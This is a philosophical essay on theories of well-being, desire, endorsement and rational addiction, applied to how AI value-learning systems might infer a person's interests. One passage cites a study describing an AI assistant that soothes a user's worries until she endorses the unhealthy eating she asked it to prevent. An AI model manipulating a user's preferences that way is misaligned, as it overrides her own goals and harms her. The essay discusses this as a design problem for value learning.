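On this theory, satisfying a pleasant craving therefore does a person some good, even when it is bad for her overall. Heathwood describes a smoker who quits and spends a month fighting intense cravings. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, so a theory based on choice implies that he had a good month. He would say it was dreadful, and Heathwood agrees, because cigarettes appealed to him all month and not smoking never did. If he had died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. Quitting is still normally worthwhile, because cancer would later frustrate many desires, including the desire not to suffer.

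Some readers will think attraction is too narrow a basis for well-being. Suppose Mara practises scales because she resolved to, though the prospect doesn't appeal to her. On Heathwood's theory, keeping the resolution does her no good in itself, though it may lead to music she loves. That is plausible for scales, but less so for a woman who nurses her father for ten years out of duty, without enthusiasm, and regards those years as the best thing she ever did. Heathwood would probably answer that she gave up some of her own good for her father's, and that a theory of well-being should leave room for sacrifice.

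In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) argues that satisfying even odd desires, such as counting blades of grass or collecting a giant heap of lint, can be good for a person, provided she can make clear to others what attracts her. The radio man would fail this condition, and a learner could test for it by asking. But most smokers would pass, since they can describe the appeal of a cigarette very well.

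Heathwood acknowledges that attraction is harder to measure than behavioural desire, because people's choices can fail to reflect it. Economists have tended to prefer the behavioural sense of desire partly because choices reveal it. As he says, a theory is not more likely to be true because it makes well-being easy to measure.

### What a better-informed self would want

Perhaps a craving fails to serve Mara's interest because she wouldn't have it, or wouldn't want to act on it, if she knew more. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a definition of this kind, which Parfit quotes. A person's good is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw the consequences of everything she could do and fully imagined them. (Some AI researchers have proposed a similar idealisation as a procedure for learning systems.)

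Richard Brandt made the idea more practical in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. He considered a desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment. For example, a smoker might picture a damaged lung every time she reached for a cigarette, until she no longer wanted one.

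Cravings are a problem for Brandt's account. If cues trigger Mara's craving, she could know every fact about lungs and still feel the urge, so the craving would survive the treatment and count as rational.

Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by bringing in an adviser. What is good for Mara is what a fully informed and clear-thinking Mara would want the actual Mara to want. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, considering the actual Lonnie's situation, would want him to want clear fluids instead. Similarly, an informed Mara might feel the pull of a cigarette as strongly as ever and still wish that the actual Mara didn't feel it.

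In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that such an adviser could exist. He argued that she would need to know from the inside what each possible life is like, but that someone who remembers a dozen other ways of living can't, for example, experience the life of an Amish woman who knows of no alternatives. If the adviser forgets each life before she tries the next, it isn't clear how she could compare them afterwards. Sobel also worried that she might find the ordinary life of the person she advises so limited that she would think death preferable, much as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

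In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati challenges the adviser's authority. What people make of a fact depends on their character, and taking in so many facts and experiences would change a person's character a great deal. The adviser could end up a stranger to Mara, who may reasonably ask why she should care what the adviser wants for her.

Addiction makes both problems worse. To judge smoking fairly, the adviser should know what it is like to be addicted and what it is like to have been free of addiction for years. If she has to learn this by experience, she might be left with a craving. If she learns it from descriptions, she may underestimate how bad withdrawal is, or how completely it passes.

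These objections are strongest against the claim that an ideal adviser defines what is good for Mara. Her better-informed preferences can still be evidence of what is good for her. Suppose Mara believes that quitting cigarettes would leave her irritable for the rest of her life. She then learns that withdrawal usually passes within weeks, and decides that she wants to stop. Learning this hasn't made her a different person, and her new preference is a better guide to her interest than the old one. Heathwood is more dismissive of informed-desire theories and calls them untenable, citing Sobel and Rosati for important problems with them.

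Even with perfect information, a person may not prefer what is best for him. Parfit mentions John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but prefers to count the blades of grass on lawns. If he knows all the facts and still prefers the grass, an informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is best for him. Parfit also points out that Sidgwick, often cited as the source of this kind of theory, rejected it. Sidgwick concluded that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, which means that some things are worth desiring and others are not.

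### Interests that do not depend on preferences

Interest-based theories start from that last thought. Despite its name, the "interest theory of value" that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry defended in *General Theory of Value* (1926) belongs with the preference-based theories. By "interest" Perry meant any attitude for or against something, which includes cravings, and he held that whatever is an object of interest has value.

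Hedonism is the simplest interest-based theory, and it deals easily with Parfit's addict. The injections give him no pleasure, and any pain they prevent is pain he would face only because of the drug, so the drug hasn't improved his life. For Mara, a hedonist would add up the pleasure of her cigarettes and subtract the coughing, the withdrawal and any future illness. If she wants cigarettes more than she used to but still likes them only slightly, the total is probably negative.

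But people sometimes knowingly prefer a less pleasant life. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Parfit thinks hedonists should say Freud's life went better for it. Quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy don't feel alike, so he suggests that hedonists stop treating pleasure as one distinctive sensation and count an experience as good when the person wants it while having it. This explains how Freud's choice could be good for him, but it also makes what is good for someone depend on their preferences again. On this version, someone who badly wants the feeling of an injection while she is having it gets something good.

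An objective list theory involves no such calculation. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. Playing the piano develops one of Mara's abilities and lets her experience beauty. Smoking provides none of the good things on his list, and a craving she can't control might count as a loss of liberty.

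A learner could apply such a list without knowing Mara's preferences, which makes the list both appealing and dangerous. Somebody has to write it, and data about Mara's behaviour couldn't show that it was the right one. Gabriel's examples include health, for instance, but Parfit's don't. Someone could also use a list to justify making a child spend hours practising an instrument she hates. Railton thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good if it failed to engage her in any way.

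Parfit ends his essay by suggesting a compromise. Knowledge, love and beauty may be worth little to a person who neither enjoys nor wants them, and pleasure in many other things may be worth nothing. What is good for someone might be to have knowledge, love or beauty and to strongly want them. Mara's piano playing meets both conditions, but her smoking meets at most the second, however much she enjoys it.

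Need-based accounts set a lower standard. David Wiggins argued in the 1980s that a person needs something, in the sense that matters morally, if she will suffer serious harm without it. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), identified physical health and autonomy as needs that everyone has. An addict who says she needs a drink usually means she wants one very much, but sometimes she does need it, because withdrawal from heavy drinking can kill. A severely dependent drinker may need alcohol or medical treatment immediately, even though she would have been better off never needing either.

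This distinction is useful for Mara's smoking. If she is in withdrawal, she may need nicotine for a while, but not cigarettes. A need-based account is much less useful for her piano playing. She wouldn't suffer serious harm without a piano, at least not in the way she would without food, but playing seems to be among the best things in her life.

### Values as a middle position

In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Valerie Tiberius argues that a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils values that are appropriate for her. This account tries to respect the person's own point of view without counting every desire. Valuing something involves wanting it, responding to it emotionally, judging that it matters and planning around it, in a fairly stable pattern. A person's values are appropriate if they suit her temperament, if she would stand by them on reflection, and if she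 can pursue them together over the years. Heathwood notes that defenders of theories like this often insist that values are not merely desires, and suggests that such theories may not fit any of Parfit's three kinds.

If Mara wants cigarettes, resents wanting them and plans around getting rid of them, smoking isn't one of her values, and giving in to the urge doesn't fulfil any. Playing the piano clearly is one of her values. If she knowingly accepted the smoking habit years ago, the answer is less obvious, because she might value smoking as part of a sociable, unhurried life. Someone who wanted to help her would then consider whether smoking fits with her other values. It probably doesn't fit if she also sings in a choir and wants to see her grandchildren grow up.

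Tiberius's theory is a middle position because nothing is good for Mara unless it connects with what she cares about, but what she wants at midnight doesn't decide what is good for her. The theory shares some difficulties with the views on both sides. Someone who has been an addict for twenty years may have built her friendships, routines and idea of herself around the drug, and so value it sincerely. To say that these values are inappropriate, Tiberius has to rely on what the person would think after reflection. That raises a milder form of Rosati's question about why the reflective self has authority.

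The theories give Mara's two habits the following standing.

| Theory | Smoking | Piano playing | What a learner would have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of desires | Good, in proportion to how much she wants each cigarette | Good in the same way | The strength of each desire, and whether she satisfies it |
| Whole-life preferences | Bad if she would rather not be a smoker | Good if she wants music in her life | What she wants her life to be like, and what she would want if it had gone otherwise |
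| Genuine attraction | Good while it appeals to her, minus the effects of later illness | Good when it appeals to her | Her enthusiasm and pleasure, separately from what she does |
| Informed desires | Bad if an informed Mara would want her to stop | Good if an informed Mara would want her to continue | How her preferences change as she learns more |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and relief, minus coughing, withdrawal and illness | Pleasure, minus boredom and a sore wrist | How she feels from moment to moment, over years |
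| Objective list | Nothing in its favour on Parfit's examples | Good, because it develops an ability and involves beauty | Whether she has the things on a list that somebody else supplies |
| Needs | Bad for her health, though she may need nicotine for a time | Neither good nor bad, unless she would suffer without it | Her health, and how far she controls her own life |
| Value fulfilment | Good only if she values it and it fits with her other values | Good, because she values it | Her feelings, judgements and plans over years |

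A learner may not always need to know which theory is true. Heathwood observes that different kinds of theories agree about most ordinary lives, because people tend to want and enjoy the items on objective lists. If Mara gets little pleasure from cigarettes, wishes she had never started and is damaging her lungs, every theory in the table except the sum of desires also implies that smoking is bad for her. The theories disagree if Mara instead loves smoking, knows the risks and doesn't want to stop. Her enjoyment then counts for a lot under hedonism and Heathwood's theory, but for nothing on Parfit's list.

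Choices come closest to revealing a person's interest on the view that it depends on the sum of her desires, but even then they are not enough. Heathwood notes that if what a person wants most is by definition what she would choose, her choices may reveal only a ranking. Adding up desires requires knowing how strong each one is. The 2.9 units that a learner infers from Mara's 95 cigarettes measure how reliably she lights one, not how strongly she wants it. The radio man would score higher, because he always turns on a radio that is off.

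## Whether endorsing a desire makes it one's own

The radio man would presumably accept a doctor's offer to cure his urge. Mara would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to the piano, but she might be grateful for one that made her indifferent to cigarettes. So perhaps a craving differs from a genuine interest because she doesn't endorse it, regardless of what happens in her brain or how smoking affects her life. Philosophers say a person endorses a desire if she has a settled approval of acting on it.

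### Three addicts

The best-known account of endorsement is in Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls a desire to do something, such as smoke, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette.

Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. Frankfurt therefore uses a separate term, second-order volition, for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, and the doctor has no such volition about the drug.

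Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. He can plan cleverly to get the drug, yet he never considers whether he wants to want it. (Frankfurt thinks that all very young children and all animals with desires are wantons.) The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to revive his desire for the drug if it began to fade.

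Frankfurt's account of free will suggests a test for deciding which of a person's desires someone acting on her behalf should serve, though he didn't offer a theory of what is good for people.

1. A desire speaks for a person if and only if she wants it to move her to act.
2. The unwilling addict doesn't want his craving to move him to act.
3. So his craving doesn't speak for him.

The endorsement test is attractive for value learning because the person supplies the standard, so nobody has to list which things are good. If Mara asks her partner to hide the cigarettes because she doesn't want the craving to make her smoke, a system that applied the test would leave the craving out of her values, even without a rule that smoking is bad.

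Mara may play the piano without ever having asked herself whether she wants her love of music to move her. Frankfurt allows for this, since some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or struggle. So a learner shouldn't treat a lack of reflection as a lack of endorsement. But it then needs some way to distinguish Mara's unspoken approval from the wanton's indifference, even though both do what they feel like doing.

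### Where the orders stop

Suppose Mara wants not to act on her craving for cigarettes, but also finds this self-discipline priggish and would rather be someone who didn't fuss about smoking. Her third-order desire conflicts with her second-order one. If a first-order desire is her own only when she endorses it through a higher-order desire, that higher-order desire seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end.

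Frankfurt saw this problem and answered in 1971 that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, and that the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work can say that no further question arises. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson called this reply either lame or an admission that higher-order desires aren't the basic notion. Refusing to go any higher is arbitrary unless something about the commitment explains why you may stop there.

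In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt tried to supply the explanation by comparing the commitment with a decision to stop checking a sum. You could check a sum forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once you are confident that another check would give the same answer. In 1992 he added that a person endorses a desire wholeheartedly when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no interest in changing how things stand. Because satisfaction is the absence of that interest, it needs no further desire to support it.

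Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction stops the regress, but people can stop wanting to change because they are exhausted. An addict who fought for ten years and then gave up hope might no longer want to be different, and on a simple reading of Frankfurt's view he would have become a willing addict. Frankfurt required the satisfaction to come from some understanding of one's own state, which excludes numbness but probably not the despair of someone who understands his condition.

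### Why the higher desire should win

Watson's main objection is that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it has no special authority. To add one to a conflict, he writes, is "just to increase the number of contenders". A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails.

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which involves judging it good or worth doing. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. On this view, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. Second-order volitions follow from these judgements. If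 Mara thinks the evening would be better without a cigarette, that is also her reason for wanting the craving not to move her to smoke.

A craving can still give someone a reason to act, because an unsatisfied craving is unpleasant. But Watson points out that this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that as well as the thing desired. This suggests asking whether Mara would lose anything if the desire went away. If a nicotine patch would do just as well as a cigarette, she values relief. Getting rid of her desire to play the piano would not replace playing it.

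The question doesn't separate appetites from values, though, and Watson doesn't intend it to. People value good food partly because they get hungry, and most would feel a loss if they never felt hunger again and lived on tasteless capsules. A smoker who loves a cigarette after dinner may likewise value her desire for tobacco, even though it is an appetite.

Watson faces his own problem in explaining what gives a desire authority, because people sometimes commit themselves wholeheartedly to things they don't judge best. A man may stay with an unreliable lover, think it a poor decision, and still have no wish to be a different sort of person. Watson later conceded that such cases are a problem for the view that what people stand behind is what they judge good.

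The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the authority comes from planning. In papers collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), he says that people have policies about which of their desires to count as reasons when they decide what to do. Mara might have a policy of giving her craving no weight. Such policies have a special claim to represent her because they connect her decisions over months and years, much as memories and intentions connect the stages of one person's life. She must also be satisfied with the policy, meaning that no other policy of hers conflicts with it.

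Bratman's account explains why Mara's request in the morning could have more authority than her request at midnight. The morning request applies a rule she has followed for a long time, whereas the midnight desire will be gone in an hour. A policy is also easier to observe than Watson's value judgements, because it shows up as a pattern in behaviour. But long-standing policies can be terrible. A patient with anorexia may have a policy of not treating hunger as a reason to eat, and may have organised years of her life around it.

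### Endorsement with a bad history

That patient's case raises a wider problem. If illness, shame or another person has produced someone's endorsement of a desire, it is hard to see why that endorsement should settle whether the desire is really her own.

Frankfurt didn't think it mattered how a person came to have a desire or to endorse it. He says people can form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, on any basis or none. In a footnote, he imagines that somebody deliberately addicted the willing addict, and he thinks both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. This is defensible as a claim about responsibility, but it is a much worse rule for a helper, who would have to treat wishes that a manipulator had instilled as the victim's own. An AI system can also be the manipulator. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll,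 Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that soothes a woman's worries about her diet until she endorses the unhealthy eating she had asked it to prevent.

Watson's account deals with shame better. He describes a woman whose upbringing left her averse to divorce, although she sees no justification for staying in her marriage. The aversion may come with guilt and moral language, but it is independent of her judgement, so he puts it in the same category as hunger and lust. Mara's wish not to be a smoker would also fall into this category if all that remained of it was her parents' disapproval. But an upbringing can also shape a person's judgements. A woman whose parents taught her that divorce is wicked may sincerely judge that it is, even when she reflects calmly.

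Another reply adds a condition about how the desire developed. John Christman argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own only if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes the related proposal that software should also respect people's preferences about how their preferences change. People generally welcome changes that come from learning or experience but object to manipulation.

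The added condition handles simple manipulation, but it works less well when the process that formed the desire also changed the person's views about such processes. Someone who grew up in a strict sect may fully approve of how the sect formed her, and the patient with anorexia may say that she discovered the value of thinness for herself.

### The willing addict and Huckleberry Finn

The test also seems to give wrong answers even when there is no reason to doubt the endorsement. The willing addict wants his craving to move him, so by this test the craving is his own, and a system that served only endorsed desires would keep supplying him with the drug while it destroyed his liver.

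A defender of Frankfurt can reply that the test was never about what is good for anyone. It identifies which desires belong to a person, and people can wholeheartedly want things that harm them. That is a fair defence of Frankfurt, but it limits what the test can do for a learner. If Mara endorses smoking, the theories of well-being still disagree about whether smoking is good for her. (Parfit's addict is the reverse case, with an unendorsed desire that does no harm.)

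Nomy Arpaly objects to Frankfurt's test with a case in which the desire a person rejects is the better one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up believing that this is theft, and he decides to turn Jim in. When two slave-hunters give him the chance, he can't do it, lies to protect Jim, and concludes that he is weak and wicked. By Frankfurt's test, Huck's desire to protect Jim wasn't his own. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim, because during their journey he had come to see Jim as a person like himself, even though he couldn't put this into words.

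Suppose Mara similarly came to believe that music is selfish idleness, and wished she didn't want to play the piano. The test would then classify her desire to play the same way as the desire to smoke, and a system using the test to help her would hide her sheet music.

Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder suggested in 1999 that a motive reflects who someone is to the extent that it is deep and fits well with their other desires and beliefs. Huck's loyalty to Jim fits his affection, his gratitude and much of what he has noticed, and it conflicts mainly with a doctrine. By this standard, Mara's love of the piano would still reflect who she is, despite her new belief. An isolated craving would reflect a person much less, since little else in their life supports it, though an addict of twenty years may have arranged everything around the drug. A learner could look for this kind of fit in a broad record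 of behaviour, without asking about second-order desires.

Endorsement also may not be what drives people's judgements about addicts. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who desperately wants heroin and wishes that she didn't. Many people feel that the desire is not part of her true self, which could be because she rejects it or because they think heroin is bad for her. In an experiment that Knobe published with George Newman and Paul Bloom in 2014, participants read about a man who is attracted to other men but believes that acting on it is wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. A system trained on annotators' labels of which desires are genuine might therefore learn what the annotators approve of.

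### Preferences among preferences

Economists and decision theorists have expressed second-order desires in the language of rankings, which is closer to what a learning system could use. Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) treats having a preference as a state of affairs that a person can rank like any other. With ≻ for "she prefers", an unwilling smoker satisfies both of these:

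smoking ≻ not smoking

(not smoking ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ not smoking)

The second line means that she would prefer to have the opposite preference. The two lines are consistent but hard to combine. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a state of affairs is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Mara values smoking tonight at 6 and not smoking at 4. If she prefers smoking, she smokes with a probability of 95 per cent, so having that preference is worth 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 4 = 5.9. If she preferred not smoking, she would smoke with a probability of 5 per cent, so having that preference would be worth 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.1. She should therefore want to keep her preference for smoking.

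This result could be avoided in two ways. Having the preference may itself be a drawback, for example because constant urges are a nuisance, and subtracting more than 1.8 for that would reverse the result. Or the 6 and the 4 may measure only how strongly she feels drawn to each option tonight, while her judgement about which preference to have uses a different scale. If so, Watson seems to be right that the important distinction is between two sources of motivation, and adding preferences about preferences doesn't remove the need for it.

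In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists expect a single preference ordering to describe a person's choices, her interests, her welfare and her view of what she ought to do. He proposed that people also have a meta-ranking, which orders the different rankings they might have. Suppose Mara has a free half-hour in which she could smoke, play or watch television. The ranking she acts on puts smoking first, then playing, then television. She might think it would be better to rank playing first and smoking last. Or, if she accepts smoking as part of her life, she might think it best to rank playing first and smoking second. A meta-ranking can express the difference between these two views without requiring her to have an opinion about every possible ranking.

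David George turned the idea into a theory of welfare in *Preference Pollution* (2001). He argues that people's welfare depends on which preferences they have as well as on whether they satisfy them. Markets are bad at giving people the wants they would choose, even though they are good at selling them what they want. A company whose advertising creates an unwelcome craving doesn't have to compensate anyone for it, just as a factory may not have to pay for its smoke.

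For Mara, this means ranking combinations of a desire and an action. The three that matter here are having no urge and not smoking (A), having the urge and resisting it (B), and having the urge and smoking (C).

| Why she smokes | Her ranking, best first | What she usually does when she has the urge |
|---|---|---|
| She likes it | C, A, B | Smokes |
| She craves it against her judgement | A, B, C | Smokes |
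| She smokes to stop withdrawal | A, C, B | Smokes |

The withdrawal case shows a gap in Frankfurt's test, under which a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. Mara would rather not have the urge to smoke, but she can't decide not to have it, so on a given evening she can only choose whether to act on it. While she has the urge, she wants it to move her, since smoking brings relief. Her desire for a cigarette therefore passes the test, and a system that relied on the test alone would bring her cigarettes and never suggest treatment.

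### Whether a system could learn what people endorse

All three of Frankfurt's addicts take the drug every time, so a record of their drug use wouldn't distinguish them. But if they were offered a cure, the unwilling addict would accept it, the willing addict would refuse it, and the wanton might do either. Few people's records contain a choice like that, although the limits people place on their own later choices can be evidence of what they endorse. Watson expected the distinction between valuing and desiring to be hard to draw in terms of behaviour, because people who value something are also disposed to try to get it. But he holds that a supposed value isn't one of a person's values if it never inclines her to act, even in the right circumstances.

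Everyday behavioural data is poor evidence of whether people endorse their desires. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's account to social media and reproduces a simplified version of the formula that platforms use to rank posts. The formula adds the probability that the user will like a post, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, then subtracts points for signs of a fake account, low-quality news or clickbait. If Mara has a 20 per cent chance of sharing a post, it gains 2 points, whether she would be proud or ashamed of sharing it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that such signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions. Brown concludes that a system can't infer second-order preferences from behaviour and has to ask users about them.

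Anyone searching for work on this topic may find "second-order preference" used in a different sense. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for training reward models, the term refers to a comparison of strength, in which someone prefers one option to another more strongly than she prefers a third to a fourth. The method treats quick answers as a sign of strong preferences. That may work well for judging chatbot responses, but someone with a strong craving might also answer very quickly, and speed has nothing to do with whether she endorses her answer.

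Asking has problems too. Mara may say in the morning that she wants to quit and at midnight that she was being silly. Watson noticed that some desires affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks the object worth pursuing only while the desire lasts. He would rely on what she says when calm, which is probably the better choice for cravings. But someone has to decide that the calm state has authority, and calm people can misjudge how bad withdrawal will feel. Franklin and colleagues observe that conditions such as rational reflection, full information and freedom from pressure are preferences about preferences. The learner can ask Mara about them if she holds them, but if she doesn't, the designers have supplied a normative assumption.

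People also report what is respectable. Mara knows what her doctor hopes to hear, and "I wish I didn't smoke" is easy to say. Even a sincere answer may not describe a desire the person had before being asked. Brown gives the example of an unhappy lawyer who wants to be a painter, but who may have formed that desire only after a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practising law. A system that asks a million smokers whether they are happy to be smokers could create some of the second-order desires it records. According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), people often know which option they prefer without knowing what process produced the preference, so their explanations are unreliable. The article recommends using stated preferences alongside behaviour.

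Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems should learn second-order preferences, which they call meta-preferences. They distinguish four combinations, according to whether someone likes or dislikes a thing and whether she approves of that attitude. A film she enjoys but wishes she didn't is a guilty pleasure. The opposite case is disliking exercise and wishing she liked it. The system would tell users what it had inferred about them, for example that they like musicals from the 1970s, and ask whether this matched their preferences more broadly. If a user said no, the system would treat the viewing as an anomaly. Ashton and Franklin note that people don't necessarily want to lose their guilty pleasures, so a system that removed all of them would go too far. They did not train a system, and they concede that a recommender could learn to change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy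 them.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) come closer to a working version in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They built recommenders that suggested things to read in real time, based on either a person's actual preferences or their ideal preferences, and tested them on 6,488 people. Recommendations that followed ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to think their time well spent, and were willing to pay more.

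This is good evidence that a system can learn something from people's ideals that it can't learn from their clicks, and that people notice the difference. It is weaker evidence about endorsement in Frankfurt's sense. Someone can think that ideally she would read more about science without wanting to be rid of her taste for gossip. People may also feel that they spent their time well partly because they are pleased to have read something respectable. And choosing an article is an easier test than addiction, where a person may endorse one thing for years while continuing to do another.

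## What choices alone can and cannot settle

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, describes an addict as someone who foresees what each cigarette will do to her and smokes because she thinks it is worth it. On this account, someone who has wanted for years to stop smoking, and still smokes, may be following her own plans even though she seems to be acting against them. If Becker and Murphy are right, a system that learns from choices can treat her smoking as a genuine preference.

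### Addiction as a plan

In their model, how well off Mara is at any moment depends on how much she smokes, what else she buys, and a stock that her past smoking has built up. Each cigarette adds to the stock, and a fixed share δ of it decays each day:

stock tomorrow = (1 − δ) × stock today + cigarettes today

If a tenth of Mara's stock decays each day and she smokes fifteen cigarettes a day, the stock settles at 150, where the fifteen she adds each day replace the fifteen that decay. If she stopped, it would fall to about 72 after a week and about 6 after a month.

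A larger stock makes the next cigarette more appealing to Mara, but it also makes her worse off overall, for example through poor health or lower earnings. She chooses how much to smoke over her whole life to maximise her total utility, giving less weight to later years. She therefore weighs each cigarette's appeal against its price in the shop and the future harm it does through the stock. Becker and Murphy call her addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later, which happens when a larger stock increases the appeal of the next cigarette by more than it increases the future harm.

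Mara's piano playing can meet this definition too. An hour of practice may make the next hour more rewarding, so that she plays more. In the model, this is a beneficial addiction, like jogging or religion, because the stock of past practice makes her better off. The definition covers both helpful and harmful stocks, so a learner could establish that both of Mara's habits are addictions in this sense without knowing which one is good for her.

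The model also accounts for behaviour that looks irrational. A strong addiction can have a critical level of the stock, above which the best plan is to smoke heavily and below which it is to stop. A small change can then make it rational to quit overnight, and a stressful year can leave someone addicted long after the stress has gone. Becker and Murphy interpret failed attempts to quit as experiments with different methods. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They think both will act once they find a way that makes the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

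Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are miserable, since misery often started the addiction. But they say that addicts would be "even more unhappy if they were prevented from consuming the addictive goods". For someone who wanted to help Mara, this is the most important claim in the paper, and it comes from the assumption that she maximises her utility. Their evidence shows only that many smokers cared about their future health, since cigarette consumption per person fell by an estimated 34 per cent in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. It doesn't show that those who carried on were right to. Becker and Murphy concede that these smokers may have been more short-sighted than the others, and their definition of rationality even allows a person to ignore the future completely.

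### Prices, taxes and milk

Prices allow a sharper test. Suppose Mara learns that cigarettes will cost twice as much next year. If she plans ahead, she cuts down now so that she will want fewer when they are expensive. If she never looks ahead, she changes nothing until the price goes up.

The standard way to test this uses yearly figures for consumption (c) and price (p):

c(this year) = a + b₁·c(last year) + b₂·p(this year) + b₃·c(next year)

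A positive b₁ suggests that past use increases present use. Economists took a positive b₃ as a sign of planning, because people who expect to smoke less next year should already be smoking less.

Cigarettes passed this test in a number of studies. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) then applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three passed as well. In its Canadian data, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. The paper's simulations showed that a product is likely to pass whenever its consumption changes slowly from year to year, because next year's figure then resembles this year's whether or not anyone planned it.

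Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the equation. An optimal plan must satisfy it, but infinitely many other patterns of consumption also do, and most of them eventually grow without limit. They reanalysed the same Canadian data with next year's price in place of next year's consumption. A higher price next year went with less smoking this year (coefficient −0.14, standard error 0.015). For milk, eggs and oranges, the effect of next year's price was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is a better test, though the data are a few decades of national totals for one country.

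Gruber and Kőszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, provide stronger evidence of planning. They found that monthly cigarette consumption fell after US states had passed tax increases but before the increases took effect, so smokers do look ahead. They then changed one assumption in the rational model, giving smokers preferences that are inconsistent over time, so that a smoker may not stick to her earlier plan. The new model also predicts that smoking falls before a tax rise, but it implies a different tax. In the original model, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smokers do to others, while in the new one it should also take account of the harm they do to themselves, which makes the best tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

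Dragone and Raggi add that the two models have solutions of the same mathematical form, so nobody can derive a test that clearly distinguishes them. The evidence that smokers plan ahead therefore doesn't show that smoking serves their interests.

The problem is more general than smoking. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that any record of choices is compatible with any claim about which circumstances make people better off, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Their example is someone who always chooses cake over a painful early death. Her well-being might depend on the options she has as well as on what she gets. She could be best off if death were her only option, less well off if she could choose cake and did, and worst off if she could choose cake and chose death. She would then always choose the cake, even though having the choice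 made her worse off. Nobody believes this, but her choices are consistent with it, so we have to rule it out by common sense.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a similar result for value learning, without assuming that people are rational. They suppose the learner already knows Mara's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

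Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces Mara's actual behaviour whatever reward function it receives, even one on which she hates everything she does.

Very different values can also explain the same choices when the planners are less peculiar. Suppose Mara smokes and plays the piano every evening, and skipping either is worth 0. All four of these descriptions predict this behavior.

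| Planner | Value of smoking | Value of piano | Best evening for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever has the higher value | +1 | +1 | Smoking and piano (+2) |
| Cue-driven: smokes when something prompts her to, as it does every evening, and otherwise does whatever has the higher value | −1 | +1 | Piano only (+1) |
| Perverse: does whatever has the lower value | −1 | −1 | Neither (0) |
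| Indifferent: smokes and plays regardless of value | 0 | 0 | All the same |

An assistant that acted on the first description would make sure Mara never ran out of cigarettes. Her evenings would then be worth 0 instead of a possible +1 if the second description were true, and −2 instead of a possible 0 if the third were true.

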